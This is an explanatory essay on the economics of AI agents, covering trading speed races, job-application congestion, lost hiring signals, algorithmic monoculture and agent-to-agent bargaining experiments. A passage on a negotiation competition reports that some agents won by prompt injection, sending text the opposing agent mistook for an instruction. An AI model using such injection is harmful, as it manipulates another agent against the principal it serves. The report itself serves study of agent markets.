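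The worldwide figure is less certain than the British one. The researchers extrapolated it from how race profits in London varied with trading volume and volatility. Other reasonable definitions of a race gave estimates between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. The worldwide figure also leaves out bonds, currencies and other markets with similar races.

The $5 billion is an estimate of the prize, and the study did not measure how much firms spent to win it. Six equal firms in a Tullock contest would spend 83% of the prize. But a real race favours the fastest firm much more than this lottery-like contest does, and the firms in London were not equal. Some of the money pays for cables and engineers, and some remains with the winners as profit. The study is therefore strong evidence that investors lose money to the race, but weaker evidence of how much of that money is wasted.

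### Auctions instead of races

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes them all at a single price that balances supply and demand. An order gains no advantage by arriving early in the interval.

In the earlier example, the firm that posted the offer at £10.01 would usually have time to cancel it. If it didn't, several other firms would want to buy in the same auction, and they could beat each other only by bidding more, which would push the price up to about £10.05. The seller would then receive the 4p that a sniper would otherwise have taken. Firms could offer investors a narrower spread because they would no longer need to cover losses from sniping. Speed would still matter when news arrived just before an auction, but with auctions a tenth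 of a second apart, a firm ten millionths of a second faster than its rivals would benefit only about one time in 10,000.

Defenders of fast trading reply that it has made trading cheaper. Aldridge cites research showing that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the shift from human to electronic trading lowered costs overall, mostly in the years up to the mid-2000s. The two sides use different baselines. Automated trading has left investors better off than they were with human traders on an exchange floor, but the race leaves them worse off than they would be if the same software traded under a rule that doesn't reward tiny differences in speed. The benefits of automation therefore don't justify the race, unless ending it would also destroy some of those benefits.

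Batch auctions might reduce the reward for speed, but *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) argues that they make everyone wait, including people who urgently need to trade, and leave traders less certain that their orders will go through. Aldridge adds that no new price can form between auctions, so news takes longer to show up in prices. Shortening the interval between auctions keeps prices more current but restores some of the reward for speed.

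The closest thing to a real test came in 2020, when Taiwan's stock exchange switched from frequent batch auctions to continuous trading. According to a study by Lee and colleagues that Aldridge discusses, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, while the prices of large companies became only marginally more accurate. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors lost more when trading smaller stocks. Taiwan had shortened its auction interval from 25 seconds to 5 by 2014, but even 5 seconds is very long in a market where firms react in millionths of a second. The switch is therefore good evidence against slow auctions but provides little evidence about auctions held ten times a second.

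Similar auctions, often called periodic auctions, are becoming more common in Europe alongside continuous trading. In April 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reported that continuous trading on public order books had declined between 2022 and 2025. Frequent batch auctions grew, as did end-of-day auctions and trading in which firms fill their clients' orders themselves. ESMA asked for comments by the end of June and planned to respond in the second half of the year. Periodic auctions accounted for 7.9% of European share trading in the first quarter of 2026, up from 5.2% a year earlier, according to Cboe's *European Equities Q1 2026 Review* (2026). Cboe is the largest operator of these auctions, so it has an interest in promoting them.

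Despite this growth, Europe may not have adopted the remedy. In a 2019 review that Aldridge cites, ESMA found that 99.9% of orders in periodic auctions were tied to prices set elsewhere. If the auctions take their prices from continuous markets, traders in them are not competing on price the way Budish, Cramton and Shim intended, and the race in the continuous markets can go on.

Cboe runs periodic auctions on one of its US exchanges, according to its *Market Metrics that Matter* (2026). Another exchange, IEX, delays all incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second to protect traders from sniping. But continuous trading remains the standard design, and exchanges have a financial reason to keep it. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), citing work by Budish and colleagues, notes that exchanges earn money by selling speed. They charge trading firms for faster data and for space near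 their computers, and these services would be worth much less if arriving first no longer mattered.

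## What happens to an opportunity when everyone's agent pursues it?

Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work, 100 employers have one vacancy each, and every applicant sends 10 applications. Each employer receives 100 applications and spends about 3 hours reading them, at two minutes each. Then agents make applying almost effortless, and everyone applies for all 100 jobs. Each employer now receives 1,000 applications, which take about 33 hours to read. There are still only 100 jobs, so an applicant's average chance of getting one remains 10%.

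Economists call this congestion, the loss that occurs when more requests arrive than the people handling them can process. If employers chose at random, an applicant who sent 100 applications while everyone else sent 10 would raise her chance of a job from 10% to more than 60% and lower the other applicants' chances. If everyone sends 100, nobody's chances improve. Much of the burden here falls on the employers, whereas the rivals in the previous section's contests bore the burden of their own effort.

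Employers get more applicants to choose from in return, though this may not help them much. If each applicant's fit for a job is a random score between 0 and 100, the best of 100 applicants scores 99.0 on average and the best of 1,000 scores 99.9. An employer who spends the extra 30 hours reading applications therefore gains less than one point on average. The gain would be larger if only one person in 500 could do the job.

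On Freelancer.com, a large marketplace for short remote jobs, the average coding job attracted 29 applications before the release of ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, according to Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). An application's chance of success fell by 55%, while the share of postings that led to a hire hardly changed. AI was probably not the only cause, because the number of workers applying grew by 46%, while the average worker sent only 23% more applications.

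Bagga and Mann (2026) argue in *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring* that the US labour market has worked less well since job search moved online because applying has become easier. In their model, an employer with plenty of applicants can wait for a better one, so it becomes choosier and keeps the vacancy open for longer. Between the late 1990s and the late 2010s, applications per job seeker roughly doubled. In the model, the workers whom employers prefer still found jobs as quickly as before, but the rate at which other workers found jobs fell by 38%.

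Bagga and Mann then assume that AI has doubled the number of applications per vacancy again and made each one somewhat less informative. The average spell of unemployment grows by 15%, and the less sought-after workers are 1.4% worse off, while the others are unaffected. Employers could use AI to read applications faster, but in this model that also makes them choosier, which adds to the problem. The model ignores the possibility that choosier employers find people who suit the job better, so it may overstate the harm.

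### Limits and fees

If everyone in the opening example could send only 10 applications, employers would save 90% of their reading time and the average applicant would lose nothing. A fee works less well. Suppose each application costs $1, which pays for two minutes of a recruiter's time at $30 an hour. If everyone else sends 100, an applicant who cuts back to 10 saves $90, but her chance of a job falls from 10% to about 1%. If the job is worth more than $1,000 to her, she will keep sending 100. The fee covers the employer's time but not the chances she takes from other applicants.

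In *Managing congestion in matching markets*, Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria study limits and fees on applications in a model where applying and screening both take effort and employers don't know which applicants have already found a job. When jobs are scarce, applicants waste effort on applications that nobody reads, and a limit helps them. When jobs are plentiful and applying takes little effort, employers waste effort screening people who are no longer available, and a limit can help both sides, though it slightly reduces the number of matches. A fee has the same effect on employers as a limit, but it leaves applicants worse off unless they get the money back. Wages in the model are not negotiated, so it describes dating sites better than it describes most labour markets.

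A field experiment supports the idea that many job applications add little. *Reducing congestion in labor markets* (Horton, Vasserman and Watt, 2024) tested a soft cap on the number of applicants for some jobs in an online marketplace. Applications to these jobs fell by 11%, even though employers could remove the cap with one click. The study found no effect on the chance of a hire or the quality of the match. Horton and Vasserman's slides on an earlier version, *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications*, reported that job seekers' chance of success rose by 17%. Because the cap was mild, the experiment can't show how tight a cap could be before good matches were lost.

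Platforms often sell exemptions from their limits. In 2023, Freelancer.com let free members apply for 6 jobs a month, while members who paid $8.95 could apply for 100 and use an AI writing tool. A limit that people can pay to avoid works much like a fee. Limits also fail if one person can open many accounts, and Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make such accounts harder to detect. They suggest that platforms will need some proof of identity as well as charges for posts or requests.

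### When a good letter proves nothing

An employer reading a cover letter learns something from the effort behind it. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why costly effort can be informative. Suppose a tailored letter takes $20 worth of an able applicant's time and $60 worth of a less able one's, and that an applicant whom the employer considers able gains $40 in better prospects. The able applicant writes the letter and comes out $20 ahead. The less able one would lose $20, so she doesn't write it. Employers can therefore treat the letter as evidence of ability. This works as long as

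cost to the able < value of seeming able < cost to the less able.

If an agent can write the letter for $1, everyone sends one, and it no longer separates able applicants from less able ones. Employers then have to treat all applicants as average. If half of them are able, average prospects are worth $20. The less able gain, and the able do about as well as before because they no longer spend $20 on the letter. If only a quarter are able, average prospects are worth $10, and the able lose about half of what they had.

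Losing a signal also saves the effort that went into it. Frankel and Kartik show that in the textbook version of Spence's model, signalling uses up exactly half of what people gain by revealing their ability. Comparing a labour market with signals to one without, they find that the information is worth the effort when workers differ widely in ability, or when signalling is much easier for able workers than for others.

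Galdin and Silbert tested whether letters on Freelancer.com worked this way. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored how well each application was tailored to the job, and they used click data to measure how long the worker spent on it. Before ChatGPT, making an application one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the asking price by $26. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After ChatGPT's release, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted completion.

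Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring by building a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulating it without written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to ask for more money, and without letters they had little to justify it, since reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

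| Simulated effect of losing the signal | Change |
|---|---|
| Average wages | −5% |
| Jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' total gain | −4% |
| Employers' total gain | up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

Employers hired less able people but also paid less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Able workers lost the most, and part of what they lost went to less able workers.

These effects come from removing the signal completely, and the changes observed so far are smaller. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and marketing jobs on Freelancer.com, from the months around the site's launch of its own AI writing tool in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring a cover letter to the job and being contacted by the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so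 people who still did the work themselves got less credit for it. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages, although their data cover only five months after the launch.

University admissions show another response. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. By 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that a detector classified as mainly AI-written, although the programme forbade this. Essays had improved since ChatGPT's release, especially in grammar and style. But in 2023 and 2024, the typical applicant who used AI was about 3.5 percentage points less likely to be admitted than a similar applicant who didn't. The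 comparison adjusts for hundreds of details in the applications, but the two groups may differ in other ways.

Admissions staff didn't use a detector, but in a separate test they could often recognise AI writing, and they gave lower marks to essays they suspected. According to the detector, about a third of the essays they thought were probably written by AI were not. Applicants who write their own essays can therefore get lower marks because other people use AI.

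Some employers have turned to harder tests. *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026) reports interviews with Indian engineering students, one of whom described job interviews as "a lot harder than what the actual job might be". Students also said that others used AI to cheat in online placement tests. These accounts can't show how common this is, but if people can still use AI to prepare for a harder test, everyone has to put in more effort and employers learn little more about who can do the job.

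Limiting the number of applications can restore a signal of interest. Someone who can apply for only 10 jobs gives up a chance at another job with each application, so an employer can infer that she is seriously interested, but not that she is able, which cover letters used to show.

### When agents share a model

Agents can make congestion worse by sending everyone to the same place. If 100 people each choose one of 100 equally good flats at random, about 63 of them get a flat and 37 have to try again. If their agents all run on the same model and pick the same flat, 99 have to try again.

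Employers' screening software can have a similar problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that firms can hire weaker candidates when they all switch to the same, more accurate algorithm. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

Here is a simple case. Two firms each hire one person from a large pool, in random order, and one applicant is worth $1,000 more to either firm than anyone else. Each firm's own staff put her at the top of their list 50% of the time, and an algorithm does so 70% of the time. Whoever misses her puts her far down the list. One firm's expected gain is:

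| | Other firm uses its own staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Own staff** | $375 | $325 |
| **Algorithm** | $525 | $350 |

The algorithm is better for each firm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and get $350 instead of $375. The chance that either firm hires the best applicant falls from 75% to 70%, because if the shared algorithm misses her, both firms miss her, whereas a second firm judging separately might still find her.

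The damage has a limit under fairly general conditions. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that the firms' combined gain in equilibrium is at least half of the most they could achieve by choosing their sources of advice together. In the example, the firms gain $700 in equilibrium, compared with a maximum of $850 when one uses the algorithm and the other its own staff. The guarantee requires each source to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If a shared algorithm is systematically biased against good candidates, the loss can be much larger. Firms can reduce the loss by not all interviewing the top-scoring people, according to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025).

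Agents that use different models may still make similar decisions. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants probably didn't suit the job, so errors don't explain the whole difference.

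*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in real decisions. The data covered 4 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, whose software scored applicants on how they played online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies, and the number of applicants whom every employer ignored was close to what chance would predict.

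Every applicant in a sample of 939 would have passed at least 52 of the vendor's 495 models. But to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation, people would have to apply for 25 jobs, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Applicants therefore have another reason to send more applications when employers use similar screening software. The similarity also makes a strict limit on applications harsher for the people the software tends to reject.

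If employers fill the same number of jobs, other applicants get the jobs that these people don't. Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that monoculture can even help applicants on average, because those who get several offers can choose the job they like best. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) concludes that the common objections to monoculture are weaker than they seem. But even if applicants gain on average, a few can be seriously harmed, since being rejected everywhere can mean long unemployment. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) adds that when models share biases, some groups are rejected everywhere more often than others.

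An agent can also be a poor copy of the person it represents. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which each person's "AI clone" can search an unlimited number of other people's clones for a good match, but every clone is slightly inaccurate. When compatibility depends on enough characteristics, people in the model do better by meeting just two others in person.

The result matters most where preferences are complicated. A home seller mainly cares about price and speed, which an agent can represent easily, while a buyer may care about dozens of things. The model compares relying entirely on clones with not using them at all, but people could also use clones to draw up a shortlist and then meet several of the candidates. Hadfield and Koh also point out that Liang's model doesn't settle whether agents searching for everyone at once would cause enough congestion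 to cancel out their savings.

### When the bargain disappears

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose one contract pays $1 if a candidate wins and another pays $1 if she loses. If they cost 48 and 49 cents, anyone can buy both for 97 cents and make a guaranteed profit of 3 cents. But buying them pushes up their prices, so the opportunity shrinks as more trading bots pursue it.

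In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why such opportunities can't disappear entirely. If prices already reflected everything worth knowing, nobody could earn back the cost of finding it out. People would stop looking, and prices would become less accurate until looking was profitable again.

For example, suppose the 3-cent gap narrows by 1 cent for every 1,000 pairs of contracts that bots buy, and bots enter until their trading profit just covers their costs.

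| Cost of running each bot | Number of bots | Gap that remains | Total cost of all bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2 | 1 cent | $20 |
| $2.50 | 5 | 0.5 cents | $12.50 |
| 10 cents | 29 | 0.1 cents | $2.90 |

Cheaper bots make prices more accurate and leave less profit for each bot. Unlike in Tullock's contest, they also reduce total spending, because the prize shrinks as more bots compete for it. People who sell the contracts get a better price, and anyone who reads the prices as a forecast gets a more accurate one. So others gain most of what the bots lose. The trading races in London fit this pattern, since the opportunities there were tiny but hadn't disappeared.

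Closing the gap between two contracts is easier than predicting whether the candidate will win. If bots run on similar models, many of them can make the same mistake about her chances. *Monocultural Biases* cites some evidence that language models behave more alike than people do when they predict prices. If the errors of any two bots have a correlation of 0.5, the average forecast of 100 bots has a typical error 71% as large as a single bot's, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. A trader with different information could profit from the shared mistake, which would help correct it.

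Fees therefore have a different effect here than in hiring. If the market charged 1 cent for each pair of contracts, bots would stop buying once the gap fell to 1 cent, because they would lose money on any smaller gap. The fee would discourage some spending on bots, but it would also make prices less accurate for everyone who relied on them.

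## What happens when agents bargain for both sides?

When a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent, neither can get anything unless the other agrees. In the earlier example, the good is worth $100 to the buyer and costs the seller $60, so a deal creates a $40 surplus and a failed negotiation loses all of it. An experiment that records only prices would measure how the agents split the surplus but could miss the negotiations that failed.

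### Why people might want a stubborn agent

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a bargainer can gain by having an agent with different aims negotiate instead, because others respond differently to that agent. Economists call this strategic delegation. For example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court over a car accident more convincingly than its customer can, because it has a reputation to protect in future cases.

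Suppose the buyer tells her agent to refuse any deal that leaves her with less than b dollars. The seller sets a floor of s dollars in the same way, and the agents split whatever is left evenly. The buyer then gains

b + (40 − b − s) / 2 = 20 + (b − s) / 2.

With no floors, each side gets $20. If the buyer sets a $20 floor and the seller sets none, she gets $30. Every dollar she adds to her floor moves 50 cents from the seller to her, so he has a reason to raise his floor too. When both floors reach $20, each side gets $20 again, and one more dollar on either floor would make a deal impossible.

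A floor works only if the other side believes it. Any agent can say it won't accept less than $30, so a seller's agent has little reason to give way unless it can tell that the buyer's agent would really walk away.

Strategic delegation can also benefit people outside the contest. In 1987 the economists Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd studied firms whose owners decide how to pay their managers. Suppose two firms can each make a good for $40 a unit, and the price is $100 minus $1 for every unit the two firms make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units, the price is $60 and each firm earns $400. An owner who rewards her manager partly for sales gets him to produce more, and the rival firm responds by producing less. If only one owner does this, her profit can rise to $450, while her rival's falls to $225.

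When both owners do it, each firm makes 24 units, the price falls to $52 and each firm earns $288. Together the owners lose $224, but their customers gain $352. But if firms choose prices instead of quantities and their products differ, owners prefer managers who care less about sales, and prices rise.

### Choosing an agent's preferences

People can shape what a human negotiator wants only within practical limits. Hadfield and Koh point out that software has fewer such limits, since people could in principle give their agents almost any preferences. They suggest studying this as a "preference selection game", in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. They describe the game without solving it, and their "race to the bottom" is one possible outcome.

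In a simple version, each person chooses either a soft agent or a hard one, without knowing what the other has chosen:

| | Seller's agent is soft | Seller's agent is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent is soft** | buyer $20, seller $20 | buyer $10, seller $30 |
| **Buyer's agent is hard** | buyer $30, seller $10 | no deal |

Each person does best by choosing a hard agent when the other's is soft and a soft agent when the other's is hard. Two hard agents are therefore not an equilibrium, because either person could get $10 instead of nothing by switching to a soft agent. In the adoption dilemma in contests, by contrast, each rival wanted an agent whatever the other did.

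The game has two equilibria in which one person has a hard agent and the other has a soft one. Neither equilibrium wastes anything, but the person with the hard agent gets three times as much as the other. Both people would therefore prefer to have the hard agent, and if they choose at the same time, nothing determines which of them will.

In another equilibrium, both agents choose at random between hard and soft. If the other side is hard with probability p, a soft agent earns 20(1 − p) + 10p on average and a hard agent earns 30(1 − p). These are equal when p is one half. Each person then expects $15, and a quarter of the deals fail because both agents are hard. If the two people would have split the $40 evenly without agents, each is $5 worse off on average.

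But people who bargain for themselves also miss some worthwhile deals. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when the buyer and the seller each keep their own value private, no voluntary procedure can complete every worthwhile sale without money from outside. If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best such procedure captures only 84% of the possible gains. Some deals that fail between agents would therefore also have failed if people had bargained for themselves.

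Software could also make it easier to cooperate. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Moshe Tennenholtz on programs that can read each other's code before they act. In the $40 game, each person could submit a program that is soft if the other program is identical and hard otherwise. Two such programs split the $40 evenly. Someone who submitted a different program would face a hard opponent and get at most $10, so neither side gains by changing. In practice, people would have to be sure that the code they see is the code that runs, and they can learn little about how a language model will bargain by reading its code.

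### Making failure less costly

Suppose the two people have already let their agents choose between hard and soft bargaining, and each agent bargains hard half the time. The people could agree that if both agents bargain hard, an arbitrator will set the price at $80 and charge each side $12. Each person would then keep $8 instead of nothing. The other outcomes would stay the same, so neither person could lose from the agreement, whatever the agents did.

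The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer called this kind of change a safe Pareto improvement in 2021. It changes the agents' instructions in a way that leaves no principal worse off than under the original ones, however the agents would have played. The principals don't have to agree on a fair division of the $40 or predict how often their agents will clash.

But the agents have to bargain as though the arbitrator didn't exist. If they take the $8 into account, being hard becomes less risky and they do it more often:

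| If both agents are hard | Chance that both are hard | Each person expects |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 25% | $15.00 |
| Each person gets $8, and the agents ignore this | 25% | $17.00 |
| Each person gets $8, and the agents respond to it | 69% | $11.67 |

In this example, any fallback worth less than $15 to each side leaves both worse off once the agents respond to it. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose changing the agents' goals so that arbitration is exactly as bad under the new goals as failure was under the old ones. This assumes that agents play two games with the same structure in the same way.

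Each side also has to be able to check the other's agent. If the buyer's agent secretly took the arbitrator into account while the seller's did not, the buyer's agent would always bargain hard. The buyer would then expect $19 and the seller $9, which is less than the seller expected without the agreement. A similar problem arises if people can replace their agents after making the agreement, since each would then want a tougher one.

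### Does toughness pay in practice?

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on how people instruct negotiating agents, a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. Participants wrote and refined instructions for their agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that warm agents consistently did better. Aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal, but they reached an impasse more often.

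The competition therefore shows the same trade-off as the $40 game. In that game, a soft agent does better than a hard one only if more than half of its opponents are hard. The advantage of warmth may likewise have depended on which other agents took part, and might shrink if every agent were warm. A friendly agent can also hold out for a good price, so warmth isn't the same as giving way. Participants chose their own instructions, so the people who wrote warm agents may have been better at writing instructions in general.

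Some agents succeeded instead through prompt injection, which Walsh lists among the effective tactics. An agent using this tactic sends a message containing text that the other agent mistakes for an instruction. If it wins this way, it takes a larger share for its principal without making the deal more valuable.

In the office marketplace that Anthropic ran for *Project Deal*, aggressive instructions made little difference. Some employees asked for friendly agents, while others wanted aggressive ones, including one who told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also asked for about $26 more. After accounting for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect on sellers' prices. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less, and aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items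 sold.

With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. But the result suggests that telling an agent to be tough may not give it the preferences of a tough bargainer. The preference selection game assumes that people can control their agents' preferences. In this market, people could change how their agents talked, and one participant's agent bargained as a down-on-his-luck cowboy, but the agents' training may have had more influence on which prices they accepted.

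Tough bargaining also does less damage when a refusal isn't final. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with language models and specially built statistical agents in the same multi-player bargaining games. The statistical agents made aggressive proposals that others often rejected, yet they obtained the most surplus. In the $40 game, a clash wipes out the whole gain. When players can keep making offers, a rejection may lose them only a turn, although that loss is significant if delay reduces their gains.

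### Whose agent gets the better price?

In Project Deal, Anthropic gave each participant's agent $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting the participants again. Participants had listed more than 500 items, and in the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

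The two runs that mixed models used Claude Opus 4.5 as the stronger model and Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest, as the weaker one. The stronger model's price advantages, reported earlier, come from items that sold in more than one run, so they compare prices for the same item. One buyer got the same broken folding bike from the same seller for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and for $65 when Opus did.

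A price difference like this only transfers money between buyer and seller, because the bike goes to the same person either way. Another comparison shows a bigger gap but is harder to interpret. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. On a like-for-like basis, an Opus buyer saves only an estimated $2.45, so the two groups of deals probably involved different kinds of items.

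People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Some of these may have been new trades that made both sides better off, but others may have been deals that a Haiku agent would otherwise have made, since both models traded in the same market. The difference therefore doesn't show that giving everyone a stronger model would increase the total number of trades.

Anthropic also asked participants to rank the bundles of purchases and sales they got in the four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run. Random rankings would favor Opus at least this strongly about 17% of the time. The results are therefore compatible with people not noticing the difference, but also with a moderate preference for Opus that is hard to detect in such a small group.

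The participants were colleagues who had volunteered and would meet to hand over their belongings, and the money came from their employer. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive. Someone selling a house has much more reason to pay for a better agent and less reason to accept a quick compromise.

Price effects were smaller in other experiments. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes simulated retail negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have if the agents had been equally capable. Retail goods usually have a known price, so a strong agent may have less room to move the price than it would with a second-hand bike.

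A stronger model doesn't always get its principal a larger share. Liang and Xu doubled the retail price of the goods in one part of their supply-contract experiment, which created more surplus to divide. Buyers represented by GPT-5.2 earned an average of $2,059, while those represented by the older and much smaller GPT-4o-mini earned $2,782. GPT-4o-mini failed to reach a deal 15.4% of the time, and 11.8% of the deals it did make were irrational. Buyers still earned more with it, mainly because GPT-5.2 left more of the surplus to sellers, who earned $2,823.

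Capability may have more effect on how consistently an agent bargains. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) divided negotiations into five groups by how much the agent's principal was willing to pay or accept. As a buyer, OpenAI's o3 obtained between 44% and 50% of the surplus in every group. As a seller, DeepSeek-V3 obtained 55% in the lowest-value group but 45% in the highest-value group. People who rely on a less consistent agent would therefore lose the most in their highest-value negotiations.

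Researchers at Yale have also simulated 15,000 negotiations between five leading models to find out which does best and why, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The December 2026 announcement did not name the models or the winner. A ranking would help people choose an agent, but if everyone switched to the winner, its advantage over other agents would disappear.

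### When agents know too much about each other

A buyer who hopes to pay $500 for something but would go up to $1,000 needs her agent to know both figures. If the seller's agent learns the $1,000 limit, it can hold out for a higher price. But agents that know nothing about each other's preferences may miss good deals. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models to see how much information leads to the best outcomes.

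In one experiment, two agents could trade goods they valued differently and send up to eight messages between them. Each knew its own values and how much of each good the other had. With coarse information, an agent also learned which goods the other valued more. With full information, it learned the other's exact values. In a separate experiment, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final price in an auction. In this experiment, coarse information meant knowing how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost.

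The results below are percentages of the greatest possible total gain, when agents traded with copies of themselves:

| Experiment | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Exchange | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Exchange | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Exchange | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
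| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In the exchanges, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 found nearly all the gains with coarse information, so exact values could add little. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 had more room to improve. Erdogan and colleagues also made good trades harder to find by increasing the number of goods from two to ten. With ten goods, full information raised the total gain for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's almost unchanged.

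Full information could reduce the total because it helped agents claim a larger share. In one case, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 with coarse information swapped two units of each good, the best possible trade. With full information, one agent gave up a single unit and got two in return. It gained from the better rate, but the smaller trade produced only 75% of the possible total.

Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain but lowers both the other side's gain and the total. In markets that gave the second agent more room for this, GPT-6 Sol made 0.63 such counteroffers per negotiation with coarse information and 1.50 with full information. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5. About half of the first agent's loss went to the second agent, and the rest went to neither.

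The losses in the auctions have a simpler cause. In the $40 example, if neither side knew the other's figures, the buyer might bid $90 and the seller ask for $70, and they would trade at $80. If both knew all the figures, the buyer might bid $65 and the seller ask for $95, and they wouldn't trade because each was trying to take most of the $40. With full information, sellers using every model asked for larger markups over their costs, and buyers using nearly every model bid less relative to their values.

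When both agents bargained hard, a single clash ended the sale because they could not revise their prices. Nobody had told them to bargain hard, beyond instructing them to maximise their own gains. Many real markets would let them try again, which might recover some of the loss.

A third experiment shows why the number of deals is a poor measure of whether agents serve both sides. A buyer and a seller bargained over the price of a single good, and Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal by

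4 × (value − price) × (price − cost) / (value − cost)².

An even split scores 1. In the $40 example, an even split is a price of $80, and a price of $95 scores 0.44. With four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70% to 93.3%, so the two sides together gained more. But the average score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24, about the score of a 94% to 6% split.

Much of this came from which agent moved first. When the agents had only two messages, one made an offer and the other could only accept or reject it. With full information, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when the buyer did. Longer conversations led to more equal deals for several models, but Grok 4.7 sellers still took 98.7% when they started a six-message negotiation.

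The auction losses persisted when the two sides used different models. Full information lowered the average result by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points for all six pairs of models that Erdogan and colleagues tested. The effect on exchanges and bargaining varied from pair to pair.

In another test, a mediator received the information, looked for the greatest total gain, and proposed trades that both sides could accept or refuse. With full information, the mediator achieved close to the maximum total gain, in the same markets where agents negotiating directly did better with coarse information than with full information. Principals who can find a mediator they trust therefore may not have to choose between finding good trades and protecting their secrets.

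These experiments compare agents that know more with agents that know less. No people took part, so the results can't show whether either group of agents did better or worse than people would have. The experiments also give every agent an exact statement of what its principal wants, which real agents rarely have.

### When agents know too little about the people they represent

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) examined this problem in a market for books. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books to each other and made deals to get everyone a book they would enjoy.

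Each participant and their agent also ranked ten books, and the two rankings agreed on 61% of the possible pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 if it had guessed. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent could still often trade away the book its participant would have preferred.

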